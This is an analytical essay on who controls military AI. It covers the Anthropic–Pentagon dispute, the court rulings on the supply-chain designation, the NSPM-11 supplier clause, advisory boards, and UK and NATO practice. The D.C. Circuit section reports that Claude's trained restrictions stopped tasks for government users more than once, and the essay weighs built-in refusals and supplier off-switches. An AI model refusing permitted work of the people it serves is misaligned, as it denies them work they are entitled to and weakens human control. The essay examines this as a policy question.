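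Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Such an arrangement would be useless to a crew with a minute to decide, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

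Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

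### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products someone might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged only one designation because disputes under the two laws go to different courts.

The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use, among other things. Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

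Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

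The early rulings differed. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

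### The rulings of August and September

On 27 August the California court decided almost entirely for Anthropic. It held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, which left only the claim that the government could not trust the company.

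The court thought the government's own behaviour contradicted that claim. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security, and agencies were still discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. But the court accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

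On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

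The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

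The courts disagree partly because the laws are worded differently and partly because each court focused on a different power. The California court looked closely at whether Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. The D.C. Circuit stressed what the company builds in before delivery, and both courts can be right on those points.

They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive and on the overseas operation. According to the California court, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. The incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct an operation, but it shows that a contractual limit can raise doubts at a bad moment.

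The September ruling matters to other suppliers because most leading AI models have built-in refusals. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what counts as a risk and left contractors less certain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested that the law addressed different threats.

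On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

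For now, the Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The California court rejected the much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, applies to every supplier. It directs agencies to use contract terms or other means to make sure that no company or adversary can, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

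The scope of those last words is unclear. In the memorandum they directly follow "materially modify", so they may apply only to modifications. On that reading, a company could modify a system with approval but could never have the ability to disable it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) requires prior approval for disabling, degrading or modifying a system.

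Suppose the patrol boat's manufacturer can shut down the targeting software through a maintenance link, and the Navy wants the manufacturer to keep that link for emergencies. The fact sheet's version would allow this if the Navy approved, but the stricter reading would not allow it even then.

The clause plainly prohibits a secret off switch, or a licence key that stops the boat's software when a payment is late. It less clearly prohibits refusing to sell the next version, because the boat still has the old one. Built-in refusals are a borderline case. A model that declines a lawful order prevents a use, but if the Navy tested and accepted the model with that refusal, the Navy knew about the restriction and approved it.

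The memorandum binds agencies, which must then put the requirement into their contracts. The secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also applies to subcontractors. An agency can terminate a contract for default, meaning the company broke it and may owe damages, or for convenience, in which case the agency normally pays for work already done.

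"Repeatedly" suggests that one refused request is not enough, but the memorandum does not set a number. It also leaves unclear whether openly negotiating for a limit counts as a pattern of conduct, so a cautious company may decide not to ask for one.

Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year where national security requires them, for example to keep a tool running during an operation, to test a model or to share intelligence about threats. They must personally report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not prohibit renewing an exception, so the Navy might keep a supplier it was supposed to drop if it could not replace the patrol boat's software within a year.

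These penalties work best when the Pentagon has alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as a way for a government that cannot outbuild the leading companies to gain leverage over them through lucrative contracts, joint security work and penalties.

### Who should decide

The government's case can be set out as follows:

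1. In a democracy, officials whom voters can hold to account should decide how the armed forces use lawful weapons.
2. A supplier that can forbid or stop a lawful use takes over part of that decision.
3. Voters cannot remove a supplier's executives.
4. A supplier should therefore not be able to forbid or stop a lawful use.

The second premise is convincing for an off switch, since a company could use one to end an operation the president had ordered. It is much weaker for a refusal to sell. If a company declines to write targeting software for the patrol boat, the Navy can hire another, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. But hiring another company doesn't solve the problem if no other company has a good enough model, or if the Navy learns of the objection after fielding the boat.

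A contractual limit lies between these cases. The government can reject the limit before signing, and if it signs, an accountable official has agreed to it. But neither side can foresee every use, so they may argue about the wording during a war.

The supplier's case starts from what it knows:

1. A developer may know of faults in its model that the customer's tests would miss.
2. Anyone who knows that a product is too unreliable for a lethal use should not supply it for that use.
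3. A supplier should therefore be able to refuse such a use, or withdraw the model if it discovers the fault later.

Amodei made this kind of argument when he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The argument supports his limit on autonomous weapons better than his limit on surveillance, which rests partly on a view of what the law ought to forbid. A defender of the government would reply that Anthropic should take that view to Congress. Anthropic could answer that nobody has to help with something they think is wrong while they wait for Congress to act.

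The government also knows things that the supplier does not, because on a closed network the company cannot see how troops use its model or what they would lose without it. If the company withdrew the patrol boat's software during an attack, it might leave a harbour exposed to prevent a mistake that the software rarely makes. A supplier that knows about a fault has a strong reason to tell the Navy at once, but a weaker claim to decide whether the software is switched off.

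Suppliers should be free to refuse a sale or negotiate limits beforehand without the government labelling them saboteurs. They should disclose every built-in refusal they know of, and they should not be able to switch off a system in service. If a supplier finds a dangerous fault, the contract should require it to warn a named military official within a day, and that official should have to record his decision. A supplier that wants to withdraw could give 180 days' notice, the time the Pentagon gave its own offices to remove Claude.

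### A company review body without a veto

Another proposal is for an AI company to set up an internal body that reviews its military contracts and advises its executives. The body could publish its findings but could not block a contract.

For instance, before the company signed the patrol boat contract, the reviewers might conclude from the test results that the software confuses fishing boats with attack boats at dusk. The executives could still sign and the Navy could still buy the software, but both would have to explain why. Publishing the finding would not let anyone disable the boat, so the arrangement appears compatible with NSPM-11.

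Secrecy is the main obstacle. The most worrying contracts are often classified, and the reviewers could not lawfully publish the boat's error rate if the Navy had classified it. They could send a classified version of their report to the congressional defence committees, if the government let them, and publish only the number of contracts they had reviewed and opposed. If they opposed six of 40 contracts and the company signed five of those six anyway, outsiders would learn that the company usually overrode its reviewers' objections, without seeing classified information.

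The company would also pay the reviewers and control what they see. Fixed terms, a guaranteed right to see test results and a rule that executives cannot edit the findings would help make the reviewers more independent. Without these protections, the reviewers might object only when they expected the executives to agree. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates behave this way.

Criticism can also harm the company. The California court found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's measures against it. The D.C. Circuit took a different view, but executives at other companies may still not want to employ people whose job is to publish objections to Pentagon contracts.

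## What advisory boards can and cannot do

A company's reviewers would depend on the rules the company gave them. The Pentagon's outside advisers work under rules set by Congress, though they have no veto. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that federal agencies set up to get collective advice from people outside the government. Congress worried that these committees had multiplied with little supervision and gave private interests a quiet way to influence officials.

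### The law on outside advice

The act has five main requirements:

- a charter, which sets out the committee's purpose, cost and reporting line, and normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it;
- a membership that is fairly balanced in its points of view;
- a designated federal officer, a government employee who approves or calls every meeting;
- open meetings, with public notice beforehand, unless the agency has a legal ground for closing them, such as classified material;
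- advice only, so that officials make the decisions unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

The board most likely to advise the Pentagon on AI is the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which Hegseth created in 2026. Under its *Charter* (2026), the designated federal officer also approves each agenda and can adjourn a meeting. She cannot tell the members what to conclude, but she could keep the patrol boat's targeting errors off the agenda even if the members wanted to discuss them. The board takes up only "specific, written tasks" from the secretary, the deputy secretary or Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. If one of these officials asked, it could study how the Navy tests targeting software, but it could not advise on whether the Navy should buy this boat because it does not advise on individual purchases.

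The balance requirement is loose. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026) promises a variety of "background, experience, and thought", and members use their own judgement instead of representing an interest group. A board of rocket engineers, investors and retired officers could meet that description without including anyone who studies harm to civilians.

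The act does not apply if all the members are full-time or permanent part-time government employees. Its other limits are in dispute. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth named three outsiders, SpaceX head Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich, to a study of future war called Project Meridian (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). They have 120 days, until 28 January (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). A lawsuit argues that the project breaks the act, and the Project On Government Oversight's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026) supports that view. No court appears to have ruled by early December. If the act applies, the project needs a charter, balanced members and public notice of its meetings. Those rules matter because SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril both sell to the Pentagon.

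### Advisers, working groups and gatekeepers

The Pentagon's boards, councils and groups are of at least four kinds.

| Kind of body | Members | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory board | Mostly experts from outside government | The official may go ahead anyway |
| Internal working group | Government staff | The official may go ahead, but a member's own superior may object too |
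| Review board with a binding vote | Set by law or regulation | The proposal stops |
| Gatekeeper | Insiders, outsiders or both | The proposal never reaches the official who decides |

Gatekeepers are easy to overlook because formally they only advise. Suppose 40 companies offer to write the patrol boat's software, and a panel sends an admiral the three offers it likes best. She makes the final choice and may reject all three, but the panel has in effect already rejected the other 37, which she never sees. She can limit the panel's power by asking for the full list, with a one-sentence reason for each rejection.

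A different weakness of internal groups is that they can stop meeting. The Responsible AI Working Council has been the Pentagon's permanent forum for coordinating its work on trustworthy AI since May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning how others were handling responsible AI while it built its own oversight system.

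The council still has no charter. GAO recommended writing one that sets out the council's roles and how often it meets, and the Pentagon agreed. An outside board could not have operated for five years without a charter, because the 1972 act requires one. But a charter does not guarantee that a board will be given work or that its work will be useful.

### What happened to the AI ethics principles

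The Pentagon's AI ethics principles began as advice from outsiders. In 2016 the Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Board, which brought in technology and business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. After the Pentagon asked it for principles, the board spent 12 months on consultations. The board's *AI Principles* lists two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises with Pentagon staff and dozens of interviews. An informal Pentagon working group, which included representatives of partner countries, met 13 times.

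The board proposed five principles in October 2019. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted them in February 2020, but with changes.

| Principle | The board's proposal | Main change on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Omits "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Promises to "minimize" bias, and omits the reference to harm |
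| Traceable | Technical experts understand how the systems work, and auditors can examine the methods, data and design | Refers to "relevant personnel" instead of technical experts |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and engineers test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life | Replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut down one that escalates a conflict or otherwise misbehaves | Omits escalation and automatic shutdown |

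The most important change was to the first principle, which no longer made people responsible for the outcomes of AI systems. If a patrol boat sank a fishing vessel, an officer responsible only for using the boat might say that she followed the procedures, whereas one responsible for the outcome would also have to answer for the sinking. The final text was firmer in one respect, because it replaced "should" with "will". Esper could make all these changes without the board's consent because its proposal was only advice.

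The board had no power over weapons, but other officials turned the principles it had recommended into procedures. The deputy secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021, and a 2022 plan listed 64 pieces of work to implement them. The January 2023 update to Directive 3000.09 added the principles. When the Department of War released the update, it explained that the AI in a weapon must be consistent with them. The three senior reviewers have to check this, so a weapon can fail their review if its AI doesn't meet the principles.

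Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles, as Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* pointed out, but that omission does not repeal them. No public order appears to have withdrawn Esper's memorandum, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, still describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's way of putting the principles into practice.

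Their force now depends on the system. For the armed patrol boat, they bind the reviewers until the Pentagon rewrites the directive, when a single deletion could remove them. For the control-room software that only recommends targets, they remain general policy, but no senior reviewer has to confirm that the software meets them. GAO surveyed ten AI projects, each in a different part of the Pentagon. For four projects, respondents said that none of the requirements matched the tenets of Responsible AI, and for three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon has at least 378 AI projects, so these ten are too few to support conclusions about the rest.

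Hegseth has also changed what "responsible" means. GAO notes that under his strategy, Responsible AI includes demanding models without suppliers' usage limits. A commander could meet that demand and still follow the five principles, but the emphasis has moved from limiting how the Pentagon uses AI to limiting the restrictions its suppliers can set. The Arms Control Association took the strategy's "any lawful use" policy to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

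Congress has not written the Defense Innovation Board's five AI principles into law. The defence authorisation act for 2019 required a senior official to help develop ethical policies for AI in operations, but left their content to the Pentagon. The board, which no longer exists, therefore had considerable influence for several years, but it could not protect the principles.

### The merged board

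On 29 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the merger of the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board. The Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon for about 70 years and had examined the Patriot shootings. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". Michael said the new board would provide "clear answers, not more bureaucracy", according to MeriTalk.

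The Pentagon filed the charter on 25 February, so the board ends by 25 February 2028 unless the Pentagon renews it. Under the charter, the board can have up to 40 members and is expected to meet four times a year, at an estimated annual cost of about $7.1 million. Members serve for one to four years, but the Pentagon has to renew their appointments annually. They receive travel expenses but no pay.

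The board has two permanent panels. The strategic options panel looks for technologies and strategies that would keep American forces dominant. The national security innovation panel studies new technologies, commercial methods and how the Pentagon adopts them. Neither panel may report directly to the Pentagon. If the innovation panel found that new targeting software was unsafe, it would first have to take its findings to the full board, whose members might disagree.

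The full board then reports to the secretary or deputy secretary through Michael, who may act on the advice himself. He helps set the board's tasks and, in consultation with the secretary's White House liaison, reviews the list of candidates before the secretary or deputy secretary appoints members. He and the Pentagon's lawyers determined that the board's May meeting should be closed. If the board concluded that the Pace-Setting Projects were skipping important tests, it would have to send that finding through Michael, who oversees those projects. The charter does not entitle him to rewrite the board's advice, but it gives the board no separate way to report to Hegseth.

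By late May the board had 33 members (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*). Its chair is Milan Nikolich, a physicist and former Pentagon research official. Other members include Steven Walker, a former head of DARPA, the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire, and Christopher Miller, who was acting secretary of defense at the end of Trump's first term. They know a great deal about how the Pentagon develops and buys technology. Soon after Hegseth approved the merger, a former senior defence official told Defense One that the board was uniformly white and largely male, and that this hurt its credibility with the public. The official also wanted the board to study AI ethics, among other subjects.

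Experts often have a commercial interest in the subjects they advise on. One member, Tom Mooney, works full time for Parsons Corporation, an engineering contractor, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026). His work there includes projects for the Energy Department and NASA. The charter keeps members out of individual purchasing decisions, and they may have to disclose their finances. These rules would stop a member from steering a contract to an employer, but they do less to prevent conflicts of interest in general advice. For example, a recommendation to buy more commercial software could benefit several members' employers at once.

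The Defense Innovation Board held public meetings, while the Defense Science Board usually met in private. The new board has so far met in private too. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, from 12 to 14 May, at which members would vote on recommendations. The stated reason for closing it was that secret and unclassified material were too intertwined to discuss separately. The public could still send written statements. The Pentagon also announced closed meetings for June (PolicyRisk's *Defense Board's Stealth Session on Missile Upgrades* (2026)) and July.

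The May meeting was about the status of a missile test site on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, not AI. The board's closest task to AI is a study of how the Pentagon should organise its delivery of software, required by section 907 of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* dates that task to 30 January. Congress Docket's *Defense Science Board study on optimal organizational structure for digital engineering solutions* summarises what appears to be an earlier version of the provision, which covered the development, deployment and upkeep of AI systems. The study could thus cover where the CDAO belongs, though the board would deliver its answer through the CDAO's current superior. The board does not appear to have published any work on AI by early December.

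### Two boards that can block

The US military already lets some boards stop a project. An institutional review board must approve research on human subjects, whether soldiers or civilians, before it starts. The Pentagon follows the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. The rule requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

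The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it by a majority vote of the members present. If it rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's leaders may turn down a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected.

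Suppose the Navy wants to know whether tired sailors notice the control-room software's mistakes. Researchers would need an institutional review board's approval to keep 30 volunteers awake for a night and test them. The board would ask about the volunteers' health and whether officers had pressured them to take part. It would not ask whether the software should help to choose targets, because under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-term effects of applying the research among its risks.

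The veto has other limits. The Common Rule does not treat authorised operational activities in support of defence missions as research, so a commander who tries the software on a night watch during a conflict may not need the board's approval. The head of an agency can also waive parts of the rule for particular research, within limits and usually with public notice.

The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board has a narrower technical job. Its specialists review weapons, explosives and the systems that control them, and a separate panel examines software. The Navy created the board after a rocket fired accidentally on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 people. For the patrol boat, the specialists would ask whether a fault could fire the gun accidentally or set off stored ammunition.

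A programme must go through this review before the fleet uses its weapon, and the board can refuse to concur. But under the Pentagon's standard method for system safety, acquisition officials decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious one needs the approval of the executive above him, and a high one needs that of the service's head of acquisition. In practice, the board's refusal probably delays a weapon until engineers fix the problem or a senior official signs for it. This power is weaker than the research board's veto, but it makes a named official responsible for any decision to proceed despite the risk.

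### Whether an AI board should have a veto

One argument for giving an AI board a veto is independence. A programme manager gains from fielding a patrol boat on time, and his superiors have promised quick results. Board members who gain nothing from fielding it can more easily refuse. They may also understand the software better than a busy official. If the board has to explain its vote in writing, later investigators can see what it knew.

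A veto would not make an advisory board independent, because the secretary of defense can dismiss its members or decline to renew them each year. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin, then the new secretary, dismissed hundreds of members of Pentagon advisory boards while he reviewed the boards' work. A secretary could use the same powers to remove a majority that opposed him, and would have more reason to do so if the board could stop his projects. A veto would therefore need to come with fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

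Critics of a veto argue first that it would weaken democratic control. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent, but they have no say over an expert board. Congress could answer part of this objection by setting the standard itself and letting the board decide only whether a weapon meets it. The 1972 act requires a statute or presidential directive before a board of outsiders can do more than advise. The Constitution would probably also require members with that much power to be appointed as officers of the United States.

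Delay is a practical problem. If a board meets every 13 weeks, a proposal that arrives at a random time waits six or seven weeks on average to be discussed. The board will also make mistakes. Suppose a board with a veto reviews 100 systems, five of which have a dangerous fault. It blocks four of the five, but it also wrongly blocks 10% of the 95 sound ones, an average of 9.5. The veto is worthwhile only if fielding a faulty system does at least 2.4 times as much harm as losing a sound one (9.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 2.4). That is easy to believe in peacetime of a weapon that might sink fishing boats, but it is much less certain when a harbour is under attack.

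The last objection is that a board's power over deployment can make it unclear who is responsible for the results. If a board forbids the patrol boat and enemy boats then destroy the pier, the admiral has to answer for a loss she was not allowed to prevent. If the board approves the boat and it kills a fishing crew, she may blame the board. The research boards suggest a partial remedy. Their approval permits a study, but the institution's leaders can still refuse it and are responsible if they go ahead.

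These objections are strong against a veto over operations but fairly weak against a veto over a specific question before fielding, such as whether the tests were realistic enough. A former senior defence official told Defense One that other policies on AI software are "window dressing" as long as testing standards stay high. The official thought the services had good reason to test well because bad software endangers their own people. This incentive gives less protection to outsiders, such as foreign fishermen. Three officials can already veto the armed patrol boat, so a fourth veto would add little. A veto on the adequacy of tests would be more useful for the exempt weapons and targeting software that those officials never see.

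### Powers short of a veto

Congress has already set up an advisory board with much more influence than the Pentagon's. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, created in 1988, oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board chooses what to investigate and publishes its recommendations unless they are classified. The energy secretary makes the final decision, but must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, normally within 45 days, and explain any rejection.

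The right to information would be the first of these powers to copy for AI. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that advisers who know only what a sponsor tells them can do little more than endorse the sponsor's view. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's charter gives it no general right to see test results. Such a right also needs defending. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the nuclear board's access to facilities and staff, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening that access in law.

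Publication lets people outside the Pentagon use the advice. Congress could ask about a warning before it funded more patrol boats, and experts could point out the board's errors. Little information about the Pentagon's AI work is already public, and Vincent reports that experts urged it in November to release more about the renamed Super Intelligence Office. But a published error rate might help an enemy, and board members may be less frank if they expect their words to be made public. A classified report to the defence committees, with a short public summary, would avoid most of these problems.

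Requiring officials to explain why they reject a board's advice takes little work and leaves the decision with them. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, when a committee that advises the president makes a public report, the president or his delegate must tell Congress within a year what he will do about it or why he will not act. This duty does not cover boards that advise the secretary of defense. Agency heads must also tell Congress within 180 days how they are acting on GAO's recommendations.

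Explanations can become a formality. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations on responsible AI, including one to address a staff shortage, but CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the current reorganisation. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May. A board therefore needs the right to return to a subject and report whether anything has changed.

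An AI board with these powers would receive the results of all 300 patrol boat trials directly from the test team. If it found most errors happened at dusk, it could recommend keeping the boat in port at that hour until engineers fixed the software. The three reviewers could approve the boat without that limit, but they would have to sign a statement of their reasons, and the board would send it to Congress. In an emergency, the reviewers could act first and explain within 30 days.

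## How Britain, NATO and other militaries divide the decisions

In Britain, the second permanent secretary, one of the most senior civil servants in the Ministry of Defence, normally approves the AI projects that carry the greatest ethical risk. The American senior review splits this job among three officials. The British rules also cover far more than weapons.

### Britain's risk ratings

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They apply to software that identifies objects in drone video, tools that recommend courses of action and language models in personnel departments. They do not cover search engines or low-risk office tools. In Britain, both the armed patrol boat and the control-room software that recommends helicopter attacks would need an ethical risk assessment. The software would not need the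 American senior review because it is not a weapon.

A project must have this assessment at the start and again whenever a material change alters its risks. The assessment combines the likelihood and impact of possible harm into a rating, which determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |
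| Major | A body that acts for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Royal Navy, which may delegate the decision |

In the UK, no type of weapon automatically requires a minister's signature. AI that helps apply physical force merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses, and the riskiest of these go to the Ministry of Defence's AI policy team. For such cases, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says only that sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers, "may be required". The published rules do not define when ministers should be involved "by exception", so officials have considerable discretion over what reaches them.

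The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the Navy's team thinks the control-room software would pose a severe risk on its own, but only a moderate one if an officer checks each recommendation. The Navy itself can then approve the software. But if recommendations arrive faster than the officer can check them, the safeguard is not working as intended and the rating is too low. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the officer can keep up.

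The directive is also less strict than its many uses of "must" suggest. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

### The senior officer in each organisation

Every major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, among them the three armed services, the ministry's police force and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns.

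These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures, training and ways to escalate a problem. They do not build, test or certify AI systems, or decide whether to deploy them. If the patrol boat's software confuses fishing boats with attack boats, the project team has to find the fault, while the Navy's senior officer has to make sure that someone is responsible for looking for such faults. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it.

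Each organisation's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of assurance every year, backed by evidence that auditors can check. In the first statements, every board named a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. The shortage may get worse because Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry puts its policies into practice.

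The second permanent secretary has also had conflicting roles. Paul Lincoln, who then held the post, told a UK Parliament committee that he had overall responsibility to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy. So the same official promoted AI across the ministry and approved its riskiest uses. Michael has a similar conflict in the American system, but two other officials there also have to agree.

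Britain's JSP 936 is firmer about stopping a system than the American Directive 3000.09. The American directive requires weapons that people can deactivate. JSP 936 also requires the ministry to act: if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry "must" take it out of use until a review "at the appropriate level". But JSP 936 does not name the officer who gives that order or define the bounds for any particular system, so each project has to settle both beforehand.

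### Britain's ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. Under the *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020), the panel offers "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on principles and policies. It is not a formal board and has no authority to make decisions, so it cannot veto or delay a weapon.

The ministry chooses the members, who sit alongside its own officials. Members have included an engineer from the weapons maker BAE Systems, the Portsmouth ethicist Peter Lee and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. Members must declare conflicts of interest, and under the terms the permanent secretary decides whether a conflict disqualifies a member.

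Members of the ethics panel receive papers at least 48 hours before a meeting and spend about two hours a quarter in meetings. The panel's terms do not entitle them to see test results or to review a weapon before its approval. In 2023 one member told a House of Lords committee that the panel had so far only commented on drafts, and that a 90-minute discussion "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, according to Drone Wars' *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). The panel has since reviewed some real projects as case studies. It also helped to develop the ministry's five ethical principles, which JSP 936 turned into procedures.

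The UK Ministry of Defence originally meant to keep the minutes of its AI ethics advisory panel private, but the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that it wanted to start publishing them. The published minutes summarise what members said without naming the speakers. For example, the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for 3 December show that members wanted people to have better ways to disagree with a machine, but not whether the ministry accepted the idea.

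That meeting was the panel's eleventh and came almost ten months after the tenth. The ministry had been reorganising in the meantime and had not confirmed who would chair the panel, so its chief scientific adviser stood in. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised to draft a schedule. The panel's influence depends on being invited to meet, because its terms allow at most one regular meeting a quarter and set no minimum.

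### Why NATO cannot approve a member's weapons

NATO has 32 members and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a common rule. It owns some equipment, such as surveillance aircraft, but most of its forces belong to the member states. When Britain assigns a ship to a NATO operation, a NATO commander can direct its mission, but Britain keeps what NATO calls "full command" and can forbid particular uses of the ship or take it back.

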